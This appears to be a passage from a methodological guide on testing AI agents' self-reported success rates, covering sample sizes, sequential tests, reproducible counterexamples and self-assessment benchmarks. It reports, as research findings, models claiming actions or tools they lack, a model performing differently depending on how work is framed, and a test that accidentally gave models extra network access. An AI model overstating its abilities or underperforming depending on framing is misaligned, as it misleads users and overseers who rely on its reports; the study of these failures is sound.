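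Good agents often fail this standard. An agent with a true success rate of 95% has only a 23% chance of completing 29 files without a mistake, and one with a rate of 99% still fails a quarter of the time. The firm can allow a few mistakes if it tests more files.

| Failures allowed | Files needed for "at least 90%" | Files needed for "at least 95%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

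With two failures allowed in 61 files, the 95% agent's chance of passing rises to 41%. The firm has to choose a row before it starts. If it plans to test 29 files, sees one failure and then extends the test to 46, it has given the agent a second chance to pass that the calculation doesn't account for.

An agent whose true success rate is exactly 90% would pass the 20-file test 96% of the time and the 29-file test 5% of the time. A developer will prefer the first test and a cautious owner the second. Neither preference is wrong, but passing one test means something very different from passing the other.

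### Stopping early

Grading takes an accountant's time, so the firm may not want to run all 20 files if the agent gets the first few wrong. But it can't just stop whenever the results look clear, because each extra check raises the risk of a false verdict. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test in the 1940s that accounts for checking after every file.

Wald's test compares two specific success rates. Here they are 90%, the claim, and 70%, a rate at which the agent would plainly be unsuitable. The firm keeps a running ratio that measures how much better 70% explains the results than 90% does. The ratio starts at 1. After each failure the firm multiplies it by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3, because a failure is three times as likely at 70%. After each success it multiplies it by 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. With both error rates set at 5%, the limits are:

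reject the claim when the ratio reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19

accept it when the ratio falls to 0.05 / 0.95 = 1/19

Three failures at the start give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which is over 19, so the firm rejects the claim after three files. Accepting it takes twelve successes at the start, which give 0.049, just below 1/19 (0.053). The agent needs between four and five successes to make up for each failure. The limits can be converted into counts of successes and failures, so the owner doesn't need to multiply during the test.

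| Failures so far | Accept when successes reach | Reject if successes are no more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | cannot reject yet |
| 1 | 17 | cannot reject yet |
| 2 | 21 | cannot reject yet |
| 3 | 25 | 1 |
| 4 | 30 | 5 |
| 5 | 34 | 10 |
| 6 | 38 | 14 |

The invented result of 14 successes and six failures falls just inside the rejection limit. If five of the failures had come in the first 15 files, the firm could have stopped testing at that point.

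By Wald's approximation, the test needs about 23 files on average if the true rate is 90% and about 17 if it is 70%. The real averages are slightly higher because the ratio usually passes a limit instead of landing exactly on it. A fixed-length test with the same two error rates needs 41 files.

An agent can pass the test even if its true success rate is below 90%. Twelve straight successes favour 90% over 70%, but by the zero-failure calculation they support only a rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence. The test accepts an agent with a true rate of 82% about half the time. The observed success rate is also a poor estimate when a test stops early. An agent that fails on its first three files scores 0%, but that doesn't show that it can't reconcile anything. If the firm wants to know how good the agent is, and not only whether to reject the claim, it should run the full sample.

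### Ten runs on each of ten files

A developer short of files might run the hypothetical agent ten times on each of ten files and report 100 results. This tests fewer situations than 100 different files would. If the agent can't read the layout of one file, that file may produce ten failures from the same cause. A different set of ten files might include no files like that or three of them.

Statisticians describe the overlap with a within-task correlation, written ρ (rho). It is 0 if every task has the same chance of success and 1 if the agent always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the others. With k tasks and m runs of each, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision is:

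effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten tasks, ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 runs are equivalent to 100 / 5.5, or about 18, independent observations. More runs of each task would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would give the equivalent of only 20. Five runs of each task already give about 17.

A correlation of 0.5 isn't an extreme assumption. It can be worked out from the variation in μ(x), the chance of success on each task:

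ρ = variance of μ(x) across tasks / (S(K) × (1 − S(K)))

The invented agent succeeds on 95% of ordinary files and 30% of files with euro payments, which make up a fifth of the total. The variance in success rate across files is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.65², or 0.068, and S(K) is 0.82, so ρ is 0.46. Its 100 runs would give about as much information as 20 independent runs. Treating them as 100 independent results gives a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points, but the true margin is more than twice that.

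The simplest safe analysis is to average the runs for each file and treat the ten averages as ten observations. Repeated runs show how consistent the agent is on one file, which pass^k measures, and whether a failure will happen again. But a new file is nearly always more useful than another run of an old one for testing a claim about a category.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of the security test, which supports a success rate of at least 78% on that simulated network, at 95% confidence. A claim that it can break into company networks in general would rest on a single task. A setup error also gave both models more access to internal systems than the Institute intended, so the results don't cover attacks that start from outside.

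### Testing a claim of human-level judgment

Overlap between tasks is a problem in published benchmarks too. Suppose an agent running on Claude Fable 5 claimed to judge AI safety research proposals as well as experienced researchers do. We could test that claim with data from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026).

Baig and colleagues recruited ten safety researchers to score proposals generated by Claude Opus 4.6. Each researcher scored proposals alone, discussed them with a partner and then revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred, so guessing gives 50%. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores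 from researchers who hadn't taken part in that discussion.

Fable 5 did best of 19 models, at 60%, or about 55 of the 92 pairs. The exact 95% interval for 55 out of 92 runs from 49% to 70%, which excludes the human estimate of 77%. A judge who was right 77% of the time would get 55 or fewer pairs correct less than once in a thousand tries at the full set. Taken at face value, the result refutes the hypothetical claim.

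However, the human figure is only an estimate based on 85 pairs, since the comparison scores tied on the other seven. It also depends on which pairs the researchers dropped to stop a few proposals from dominating the benchmark, and other choices gave figures from 70% to 82%. Even if Fable 5's true rate were 70%, it would get a result this low only about 2% of the time.

The overlap between pairs is a more serious problem. The 92 pairs use only 50 proposals, and four of those appear in ten pairs each, so a model that misjudges one of the four may get several pairs wrong. Baig and colleagues also report results without those four proposals, which leaves 52 pairs that are closer to independent. On these, Fable 5 scored 62%, with an interval of 47% to 75%, and humans scored about 70%. A judge with a true rate of 70% would score 62% or lower about 12% of the time. The result is therefore consistent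 with human-level judgment, but mainly because the test is small. The researchers would need roughly 210 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of telling 62% from 70%.

Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would get at least 55 right about half the time. Models given the same pairs aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but it is a good reason not to judge the top score as if only one model had been tested. Fable 5's score did rise from 48% to 60% when it had more computation for reasoning, which is some evidence that the result isn't pure luck.

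The comparison also differs from a strict test of an agent's claim in two ways. First, the researchers had discussed the proposals with a partner, and the models had not. Discussion seems to matter, because on the wider set of proposals the researchers' first, solo preferences matched other researchers' only 53% of the time. In 17% of the disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal. Second, Fable 5 refused some of the questions, and Baig and colleagues filled the gaps with its answers to related versions or, if there were none, with answers from Claude Opus 4.8. This affected only 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt and is reasonable in a benchmark, but another model's answers shouldn't count in a test of Fable 5's own claim.

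Models released after Fable 5 did no better on this task. Baig and colleagues tested nine, which scored between 46% and 59%.

The result is the opposite for a slightly different category of work, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them efficiently. TasteVal measures this by giving a model a fixed research problem. Sherburn compared 20 models with the best human attempt on each of eight tasks. The human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Eight tasks is a small sample, but the whole interval is above 1, so a claim to match experts at designing experiments passes. An agent that claimed "human-level research judgment" without specifying which category of work it meant could cite whichever result supported the claim.

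## What a reproducible counterexample must show

The 14-out-of-20 result was enough to reject the invented agent's claim of a 90% success rate, but it doesn't show which kinds of files the agent gets wrong or whether it would fail on them again. A reproducible counterexample shows both. It is a type of task on which the agent fails repeatedly, described well enough that anyone can produce new tasks of that type and run the agent on them.

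### Popper's rule

The idea that a counterexample must be reproducible comes from the philosophy of science. In *Falsifiability*, a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper argues that scientists should treat a theory as falsified only when they find a "reproducible effect" that contradicts it. A few stray observations are hardly a reason to reject it. Someone must also propose a modest hypothesis that describes the effect, and this "falsifying hypothesis" must survive tests of its own. For example, the statement that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo would falsify "All ravens are black", because anyone can go to the zoo and look.

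In the invented bookkeeper example, "The agent gets files with split payments wrong" is a falsifying hypothesis because it predicts what will happen with files nobody has tried yet. "The agent got June wrong" makes no such prediction, so it is a stray observation.

The biologist J. H. Woodger asked how often someone has to reproduce an effect before it counts as reproducible. Popper answered that in some cases no one has to, as long as others could check it. That works for something stable, such as a raven's colour, but an agent's behaviour is partly random, so a single failure may not recur. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes in land over four decades of satellite images, ran each model three times on 226 questions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 89 wrong answers, and only 45 came from questions it got wrong every time. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it was 93 out of 109. Seeing either model fail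 a question once would not have shown whether it would fail every time.

Unlike the claim about ravens, a claim of 90% success can be true even if the agent always gets one type of file wrong, as long as that type is rare.

### What the record should contain

A developer who receives a complaint about a failed file has to be able to reproduce the failure. A usable counterexample therefore includes:

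- The agent's claim, word for word, with its conditions and the date.
- The agent's version and settings, including its tools, its instructions and how much reasoning it may do.
- A rule or a program that generates new tasks of the type. A program should take a seed, which is a number that fixes its random choices. The same seed gives the same files again, and a new seed gives new ones.
- A checker that decides whether a result is correct, and the correct answers it uses.
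- The outcome of every run, with several runs on each task.
- Matched easier tasks that the agent passes, as similar as possible to the ones it fails.
- Evidence that the failed tasks belong to the category in the claim.

People are most likely to leave out the matched tasks. Without them, 54 failures in 60 runs could mean that the agent can't do split payments or that its connection to the ledger was down all afternoon. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) uses the same idea, pairing each impossible problem with a consistent, solvable twin. One of its analyses covers only the pairs whose twin both models had solved. If a model misses the contradiction in one of those pairs, the reason is unlikely to be that it can't do the engineering.

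A counterexample must include evidence that the failed task belongs to the category the claim covers. For example, a failure on a 5,000-line statement would not refute a claim limited to statements of up to 200 lines.

### The split-payment case

The earlier examples assumed that payments in euros caused most of the invented agent's mistakes. Suppose instead that the owner looks at the six failed files and finds that five contain split payments, in which one line on the bank statement settles several ledger entries. For example, a customer transfers $900 to pay invoices of $400, $300 and $200. The agent looks for a ledger entry of $900, doesn't find one, and reports four mismatches where there are none.

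Of the 14 files that the agent got right, only one contains a split payment. If split payments made no difference, an overlap between split payments and failures at least this strong would occur about 0.2% of the time. But the owner found the pattern by searching the failures for common features. With twenty features to check, the chance that at least one would fit this well by luck is roughly 4%. The pattern is a good reason to run a new test, but not strong enough evidence to skip it.

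The owner takes twelve unused files without split payments and has a programmer write a short program that makes a second version of each. The program finds a customer who paid several invoices separately during the month and replaces those bank lines with one line for the total, but leaves the ledger unchanged. The two versions have the same totals and customers, and the version with the split payment is slightly shorter, so length can't explain why it is harder. The agent then attempts every version five times.

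| Invented result | Twelve files with split payments | Twelve matched files without them |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 6 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Files right in all five runs | 0 | 10 |
| Files right in three of the five runs | 0 | 2 |
| Files right in two of the five runs | 3 | 0 |
| Files wrong in all five runs | 9 | 0 |

The 60 runs in each column are not independent, so it is safer to compare the files pair by pair. In all twelve pairs, the agent did worse on the version with the split payment. If split payments made no difference, that would happen less than once in 4,000 tries.

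The sixth failed file from the original test has no split payments. The owner runs it five more times, and the agent gets it right four times. This is the kind of stray failure Popper had in mind, and it adds nothing to the case beyond counting as one of the original failures.

### What the case refutes

The result refutes the unqualified claim "I can reconcile your bank statements." The agent nearly always gets a common type of the firm's ordinary statements wrong, and a customer who heard the claim would have had no reason to expect this.

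Whether it also refutes the written claim of at least 90% depends on how common split payments are. If s is the share of files that contain them, the measured rates give:

overall success rate = 0.10 × s + 0.93 × (1 − s)

| Share of files with split payments | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 93% |
| 4% | 90% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 68% |
| 60% | 43% |

The claim fails once more than about 4% of files contain split payments, or about 6% if the agent's true rate on other files is 95%. In the random sample, 6 of 20 files (30%) contained them. The exact 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 12% to 54%, so the claim is false for this firm even at the low end. The owner could find the exact share by checking the accountant's records for all 60 files, without running the agent again.

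The same agent's claim might hold elsewhere. For example, a landlord whose tenants each make one rent payment a month would rarely have a split payment, while a wholesaler whose customers settle a month's invoices together might have them in most files.

The agent may still be able to handle files without split payments, and 56 successes in 60 runs is decent evidence that it can. The developer can narrow the claim to those files, but that is a new claim and needs its own test.

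The random sample of 20 is still the better guide to the agent's overall success rate. Adding the two columns together gives 62 successes in 120 runs, or 52%, but that figure depends on the owner's choice to make half the files difficult, so it doesn't measure how often the agent succeeds in the firm's usual bookkeeping.

### Rival explanations

Both versions of each file had the same instructions, tools, time limit and checker. This rules out any fault that would affect all the files equally, but not one that affects only split payments. Suppose the checker requires three separate matches for the $900 transfer, and the agent correctly reports one match with three parts. The checker would fail every correct answer on the split files and pass those on the twins, which is almost exactly the observed pattern. The owner therefore has to check each explanation separately.

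| Explanation | Check | Invented result | Would it save the written claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | Give two human bookkeepers the same instructions and four of the split files | Both reconcile all four | Perhaps, if nobody could tell what counted as correct |
| Missing tool | Read the logs to see whether the agent received every line of both documents | It did in all 54 failed runs | No, because the claim names the agent's tools |
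| Faulty grader | Put the accountant's own solutions through the checker, and regrade 20 failed runs by hand | The solutions pass and the 20 runs still fail | Yes |
| Too little time | Count the failed runs that reached 30 minutes, and repeat some with two hours | None reached the limit, and the repeats fail | No, because the claim sets the limit |
| Lack of effort | Describe the same files once as a client's accounts and once as a practice exercise | No clear difference | No, because the claim is about the results a customer gets |

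Published benchmarks take similar precautions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 image questions that people find easy, filters out ambiguous questions, verifies the answers and checks that each image contains the evidence needed to answer. A wrong answer is then more likely to reflect a limit of the model's vision than a misunderstanding of the task.

Lack of effort is the hardest explanation to rule out, because the owner can try only a few ways of describing the work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models performed differently depending on how people framed the work. If the invented agent did better when the owner called the files a client's accounts, the claim would still be false for the framing that failed, but the developer would need to fix the instructions rather than the matching. The record should therefore include the exact wording of the request.

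The developer may offer other explanations for the failure, and some will be right. But people can rescue any theory by adding an assumption, changing a definition or doubting the experimenter, so Popper accepts an added assumption only if it makes the theory easier to test. This rule excludes "Those files were unusual", which predicts nothing, but allows "The agent ran out of time", which predicts that the agent will succeed with two hours.

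Changing a definition is the most tempting of these moves for a developer. Popper discusses a philosopher who treated the melting point of lead as part of the definition of "lead", so that a metal which melted at another temperature would not be lead. A developer does the same by replying that a statement with split payments isn't really a normal bank statement. The written rule for the category prevents this because it covers all of this firm's month-end files. A developer who distrusts the owner's test can do a counter-experiment by running the program with a new seed.

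### Claims that an inspection can refute

A tester can refute some claims without a test run, by showing that the agent has no means of doing the work. Suppose a bookkeeping agent tells a business owner, "I can download your statements from the bank every month." The agent's tool list is enough to refute this, because it contains only a PDF reader and a ledger tool, and neither can connect to a bank.

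The inspection has to cover every means the agent has of doing the task. An agent with no PDF reader but with permission to write and run programs might write its own PDF reader. Inspection can show that an agent lacks the means to do a task, but it can't show that the agent does the task well. An agent that has a ledger tool may still be bad at reconciliation.

In *Protective Capacity Hallucination*, Lee (2026) studied claims of this kind in eight models. Each model was given a role, such as the assistant at a water park or a restaurant, but no tools and no account of its limits. It then dealt with someone who was hurt or in a dispute. Each model went through 17 situations 100 times, for 13,600 sessions in all. Lee counted the sessions in which the model offered to do something it could not do, or claimed to be doing it. A small model acting as a flight attendant's assistant told a passenger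 that it would "gently fan your arm with my hand".

The table gives the percentage of such sessions for four models in some of the situations. In half of them, one person described what had happened, and in the others everyone involved spoke.

| Situation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant dispute, one person's account | 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
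| Restaurant dispute, both people speaking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Bar injury, one person's account | 1 | 96 | 0 | 0 |
| Bar injury, both people speaking | 99 | 100 | 61 | 98 |
| Violence by a partner, one person's account | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Violence by a partner with a blade, both speaking | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Models made far more impossible claims in response to a quarrel over a table than to a stabbing. Lee suggests that safety training has given models a set response to violence between partners, such as a referral to a crisis line, and that they improvise where they have none. If so, telling an agent what it can't do should help, but the study didn't test that. It also used only one wording for each situation, and the versions with several speakers had an extra instruction about reply format, so the number of speakers may not be the whole cause.

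Lee counts "I'll call the police", a statement about one action, together with "I can help contact venue management", a claim of ability, so these percentages are not rates of false general ability claims. Both statements assume a telephone or message channel that the model doesn't have, so checking its tools refutes both.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a marked improvement in hallucination over Claude Sonnet 4.6. Yet in the six service disputes with several speakers, Sonnet 5 claimed impossible actions in 91% to 100% of sessions. These results don't contradict the report, since the older model might have done even worse, but a general improvement in honesty evidently doesn't guarantee accurate claims about tools.

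*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a more direct test. It used 500 prompts that call for tools the model doesn't have, such as ones for running code or querying a database, and another 500 that refer to missing attachments or contain unfilled blanks. On one of the two sets, the model avoided inventing anything in 84.8% of cases, so it invented something in about one case in seven. Stronger models have followed, and they may invent things less often.

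An agent can also refute its own claims by contradicting itself. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models write tasks they considered feasible and tasks they considered infeasible. Each model later received 400 of each kind and had to either attempt the task or declare it infeasible. If it had originally called the task infeasible, it also had to give the same reason as before. Even in the best result, the later response matched the original on only 80% of tasks. If a model calls the same task feasible once and infeasible another time, one verdict must be wrong, and a tester can establish this without grading any work.

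For tasks at the limit of the models' skill or computing power, when the verdict changed, the models had almost always called the task feasible when writing it and infeasible when asked to do it. That looks like overconfidence in the first verdict, although the second could equally have been too cautious. Kale and Nadadur tested models from 2024 and measured consistency, not whether any tool was actually missing.

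### Humanity's First Exam

Researchers have begun to collect failures in a form that others can use. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) started with 500 prompts from social media posts, public lists of failures and elementary exams, and used them to sort the failures into 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions, keeping only those that people would find easy and that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. In one example, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

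The researchers expanded the questions into 136 families of four close variants, for a total of 544 questions. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all four variants, the same five averaged 86%. On a lenient version of the measure that gives a model several chances, all five scored 100%.

The five models' remaining failures are mostly intermittent. They refute the claim that a model always answers elementary questions correctly, but they are compatible with the claim that it answers 95% of them correctly. By contrast, the invented bookkeeper never handled split payments correctly on nine of the twelve files.

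The exam's scores don't estimate how well models answer everyday questions, since every family of questions began with one that some model had answered wrongly. A question that one model got wrong in May is also not a counterexample to a different model's claim in December. The collection is more useful as a source of hypotheses. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Someone who doubted an agent's claim to count stock from photographs could start from the miscounting result, generate new photographs with known numbers of boxes, and check whether the agent miscounted them.

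### Why counterexamples expire

A counterexample applies only to the version of the agent that was tested. For example, if a record proves that version 1.0.0 could not handle split payments and the developer then releases version 1.1.0, the record doesn't show whether the new version can handle them, though it remains valid for version 1.0.0.

Failures can go out of date quickly. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test for models, included only questions that the models of the time failed. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the best score was 8.3% at launch and that Gemini 3 had reached 48.4% by February 2026. Rojas reports that Google is running a public competition until 15 December 2026 to find everyday questions that current models get wrong, so that Humanity's First Exam stays difficult. A change of harness can also raise an agent's score without a new model, as it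 did for GPT-6 Astra on puzzle games.

Developers may also train on a published counterexample, so Google keeps 432 of the 544 questions private. The invented firm has an easier solution because its program can make new files. If version 1.1.0 passes the twelve old files but fails twelve made with a new seed, the developer hasn't fixed the underlying problem.

Showing that a failure no longer occurs also takes repeated runs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* found two apparent differences between newer and older versions of models, but each rested on a single run of the older version. Only one difference held up in a second round of tests. One success on a file with a split payment would give the firm little evidence that the failure has gone, since even version 1.0.0 succeeded in six of 60 runs.

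If the new version passes, the 90% claim must still be tested on a fresh random sample. An update that teaches the agent to group payments might also lead it to group unrelated ones, and the twelve split files would not reveal that.

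## Comparing claims across several kinds of work

An agent that always claims a 90% success rate will be right about any category of work in which it happens to succeed 90% of the time. If a firm tests only that category, the agent will appear to know its limits, even if it also claimed 90% for work it usually gets wrong. Testing claims about more categories makes the agent less likely to look accurate by luck. It also shows whether the agent can tell the work it does well from the work it does badly, which a firm needs to know when deciding what to delegate. A list of estimated success rates, one for each category of work, is called an ability profile.

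### Three scores for an ability profile

Suppose the bookkeeper also offers to run the firm's payroll and check its expense claims. It states a success rate for each kind of work, and the firm tests it on all three.

| Category (invented) | Claimed | Measured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statements | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| Payroll | 80% | 95% | −15 points |
| Expense claims | 85% | 90% | −5 points |

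The agent does worst at the work where it rates itself highest, and best at the work where it rates itself lowest. An owner who compared only the averages would miss this, because the average claim and the average result are both 85%.

*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well language models estimate their own accuracy in different subjects, uses three scores that reveal such errors. The first is called Capability Boundary Fidelity, though "profile score" is a plainer name.

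profile score = 1 − average of |claimed − measured|

signed bias = average of (claimed − measured)

shape error = average of |(claimed − average claimed) − (measured − average measured)|

The vertical bars mean that the size of a difference counts but its direction doesn't. A perfect profile has a profile score of 1. A positive signed bias is overconfidence and a negative one is underconfidence. Shape error ignores the overall level and measures only how badly the claims misjudge the differences between categories, so lower is better. For the invented bookkeeper, with the rates written as fractions:

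profile score = 1 − (0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.87

signed bias = (0.20 − 0.15 − 0.05) / 3 = 0

shape error = (|0.05 − (−0.15)| + |−0.05 − 0.10| + |0 − 0.05|) / 3 = 0.13

The next table compares this profile with three others that the agent might have given. The measured rates are the same throughout.

| Claims for bank statements, payroll, expenses (invented) | Profile score | Signed bias | Shape error |
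|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 85% | 0.87 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 85% for everything | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 50% for everything | 0.65 | −0.35 | 0.10 |
| 40%, 65%, 60% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0 |

A constant guess of 85% gets the best profile score, but the owner can't use it to decide which job to hand over. The profile in the last row is 30 points too low everywhere and scores much worse, but it is more useful. It is lowest for bank statements, where the agent is in fact weakest, and the owner could correct the overall level after a few tests. A single score combines errors in level and shape, so a report on an agent's profile should give the signed bias and the shape error separately.

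Some real models come close to a constant guess. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Sonnet stated much the same confidence on easy and hard questions. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem in a task where a model predicts whether an edit to a prompt will change its answer. If only 5% of edits change the answer, a model that always predicts "no change" is right 95% of the time without knowing anything about the particular edit. The paper therefore scores each model by how much it improves on such a simple rule. For an ability profile, the equivalent rule is to give every category the agent's average success rate.

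### How LADDER works

LADDER uses 500 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. It takes 25 questions from each of 20 subjects, such as astronomy and formal logic. Each of 18 models completed 50 sessions of 50 questions. After each answer, another language model replied, playing a user who was an expert in three of the subjects. On those subjects, it was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. On the others, it was instructed to accept right answers and either accept wrong ones or express uncertainty.

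Yin and colleagues then compared estimates of the model's accuracy in each subject, made with different amounts of information.

| Level | Information available | Who makes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nobody: every subject gets 50% |
| 1 | The names of the subjects | The model |
| 2 | The session's questions and the user's replies | The model or a statistical method |
| 3 | Which answers were really correct | A program that counts them |
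| 4 | The model's measured accuracy in each subject | The model, which only has to repeat it |

Level 1 is the closest to a general ability claim, because the model sees no questions and has no results to learn from. It is still an easier case than the invented bookkeeper's, because MMLU dates from 2021 and a model could have read about other models' scores on it during training.

All 18 models repeated the figures perfectly at level 4, so their errors at the other levels don't come from trouble filling in a list of percentages.

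### Strong models that understated themselves

At level 1, unaided estimates had a better profile score than a constant estimate of 50% for 14 of the 18 models. The table shows eight of them and also gives the profile score at level 2 when the model itself read the session's history.

| Model | Accuracy | Constant 50% | Unaided | After reading the history | Signed bias, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
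| GLM-5 | 96% | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| GLM-5.1 | 94% | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 93% | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.41 | −0.68 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83% | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.76 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 | +0.25 |
| Mistral-7B | 42% | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.64 | +0.20 |

Beating the constant 50% is easy for a model that gets more than 90% of the questions right, since almost any confident answer would do it. The four models that failed to beat it were DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three small models with accuracy between 42% and 61%, for which 50% is a good guess.

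DeepSeek-V4-Pro's bias of −0.68 means that it claimed it would get about 25% of answers right on average, when it got 93% right. Picking one of four options at random also gives 25%, so the model may have taken the request for an estimate "without any interaction history" as a question about guessing. This is conjecture, but real self-doubt is less likely because on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of questions, it claimed 86% on average and got 86%.

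The finding that the Claude models understated their success rates is less certain than it looks, because LADDER scores only answers that software could read as one of the four options. It scored 1,167 of 2,500 attempts for Claude Opus 4.7 and 914 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.7 claimed a success rate of about 68%. If every unscored attempt counted as a failure, its actual rate would be 42%, and it would have overstated its success rate by about 26 points instead of understating it by 23. Excluding those attempts is fair if the cause was a lost connection, but less so if the model didn't follow the answer format. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen2.5-7B had nearly complete records, so their figures don't have this problem.

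### Whether models know their weak subjects

Each session had only two or three questions per subject, so a subject's measured accuracy could easily be 50% or 100% by chance. Merging all of a model's sessions gives steadier figures. For GPT-5.5, merging lowers the shape error from 0.106 to 0.042, so more than half of the original error may have been noise.

Even with merged sessions, few models' estimates identified their strong and weak subjects well. A flat profile, which gives every subject the same figure, has a shape error equal to the average distance between the subjects' accuracies and their mean. The unaided estimates had a lower shape error than the flat profile for only five of the 18 models, and most of those differences were tiny. GPT-5.5 (0.042 against 0.051) and GLM-5 (0.034 against 0.041) were among the five. Claude Opus 4.7 (0.075 against 0.059) and GLM-5.1 (0.133 against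 0.050) had higher shape errors than the flat profile.

Those models may still have had the subjects in the right order. Suppose an agent's true rates in two categories are 80% and 90%, and it claims 60% and 95%. It has the order right but exaggerates the gap, so its shape error is 0.125, compared with 0.05 for a flat profile. Yin and colleagues recommend also reporting a rank correlation, which depends only on the order but is undefined for a flat profile.

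The strongest models may also have had few real weaknesses. If a model is right 93% of the time, its score on a subject with 25 questions has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, as large as the average difference between subjects for GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.5's "weak" subjects may just have had harder questions than usual.

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested the order directly, using more recent models and much more data. They gave 33 models that can interpret images a definition and two example questions for each kind of task, such as counting objects or reading charts. Each model then predicted how many of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right. GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions averaged 86% and its actual scores averaged 87%, so its signed bias was almost zero. But its lowest predicted score was for finding small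 details in large images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

The open models' estimates identified the harder task in a pair only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing, while the average results of the other models identified it 94% of the time. When asked directly which of two tasks they would do better at, models chose correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 was an exception when it estimated each task separately, getting 85% correct, but it got only 49% correct when asked to choose. If the invented firm wants to compare bank statements with payroll, it therefore has reason not to rely on the choice question.

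Categories can also differ in the size or quality of the input. In a counting test by Kim and Moon, 22 of 27 open models predicted nearly the same accuracy for images with 21 to 50 objects as for images with one to three, although their actual accuracy fell. If bookkeeping agents make the same mistake, the hypothetical bookkeeper might claim 90% for both short and long statements, so the firm should ask about and test each length separately.

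An agent's ability to judge its own answers may vary between kinds of work too. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions in six areas. In five of the areas, the model answered and then chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The main measure is the share of wrong answers that a model withdrew minus the share of right answers it withdrew. Twelve of the models behaved differently enough between areas for Cacioli to classify them differently.

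Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, scoring 8 points on learning made-up words and 93 on comparing numbers. But it got only about two of the 88 number questions wrong, so the 93 depends on how it handled those two answers. Each model also saw each question only once. The battery is therefore weak evidence about how much self-judgment varies, and it tested judgments of answers already given, not claims made in advance. It is still a reason to check an agent's self-assessment in each area instead of assuming that accuracy in one carries over to others.

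### Learning from users' replies

In LADDER, reading a session's history made the profile score worse for 15 of the 18 models, though an agent could in principle correct a bad profile by learning from its users. GLM-5's score fell from 0.90 to 0.57. The three models that improved, Qwen2.5-7B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, had started with large errors.

Users' replies contained little reliable information about whether the answers were right. In one session, Qwen-Plus gave a wrong answer about how many Americans value a free press, and the user thanked it and called the result reassuring. Users often replied to right answers with a question, such as a request to explain further. The software that Yin and colleagues used to sort the replies found a clear verdict on only 5% to 16% of answers, partly because its rules missed phrases such as "that was accurate".

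To see whether wrong or missing verdicts did more harm, they estimated each subject's accuracy by counting the verdicts over all sessions. The profile score averaged 0.85. Correcting the wrong verdicts raised it to 0.89, and adding the missing ones as well raised it to 1, because the count then matches the true results exactly. Missing verdicts therefore caused most of the loss. With so few verdicts, using one overall average for every subject gave a better profile score than four subject-by-subject methods for 14 of the 18 models. That number fell to 11 when better rules for sorting the replies found more verdicts.

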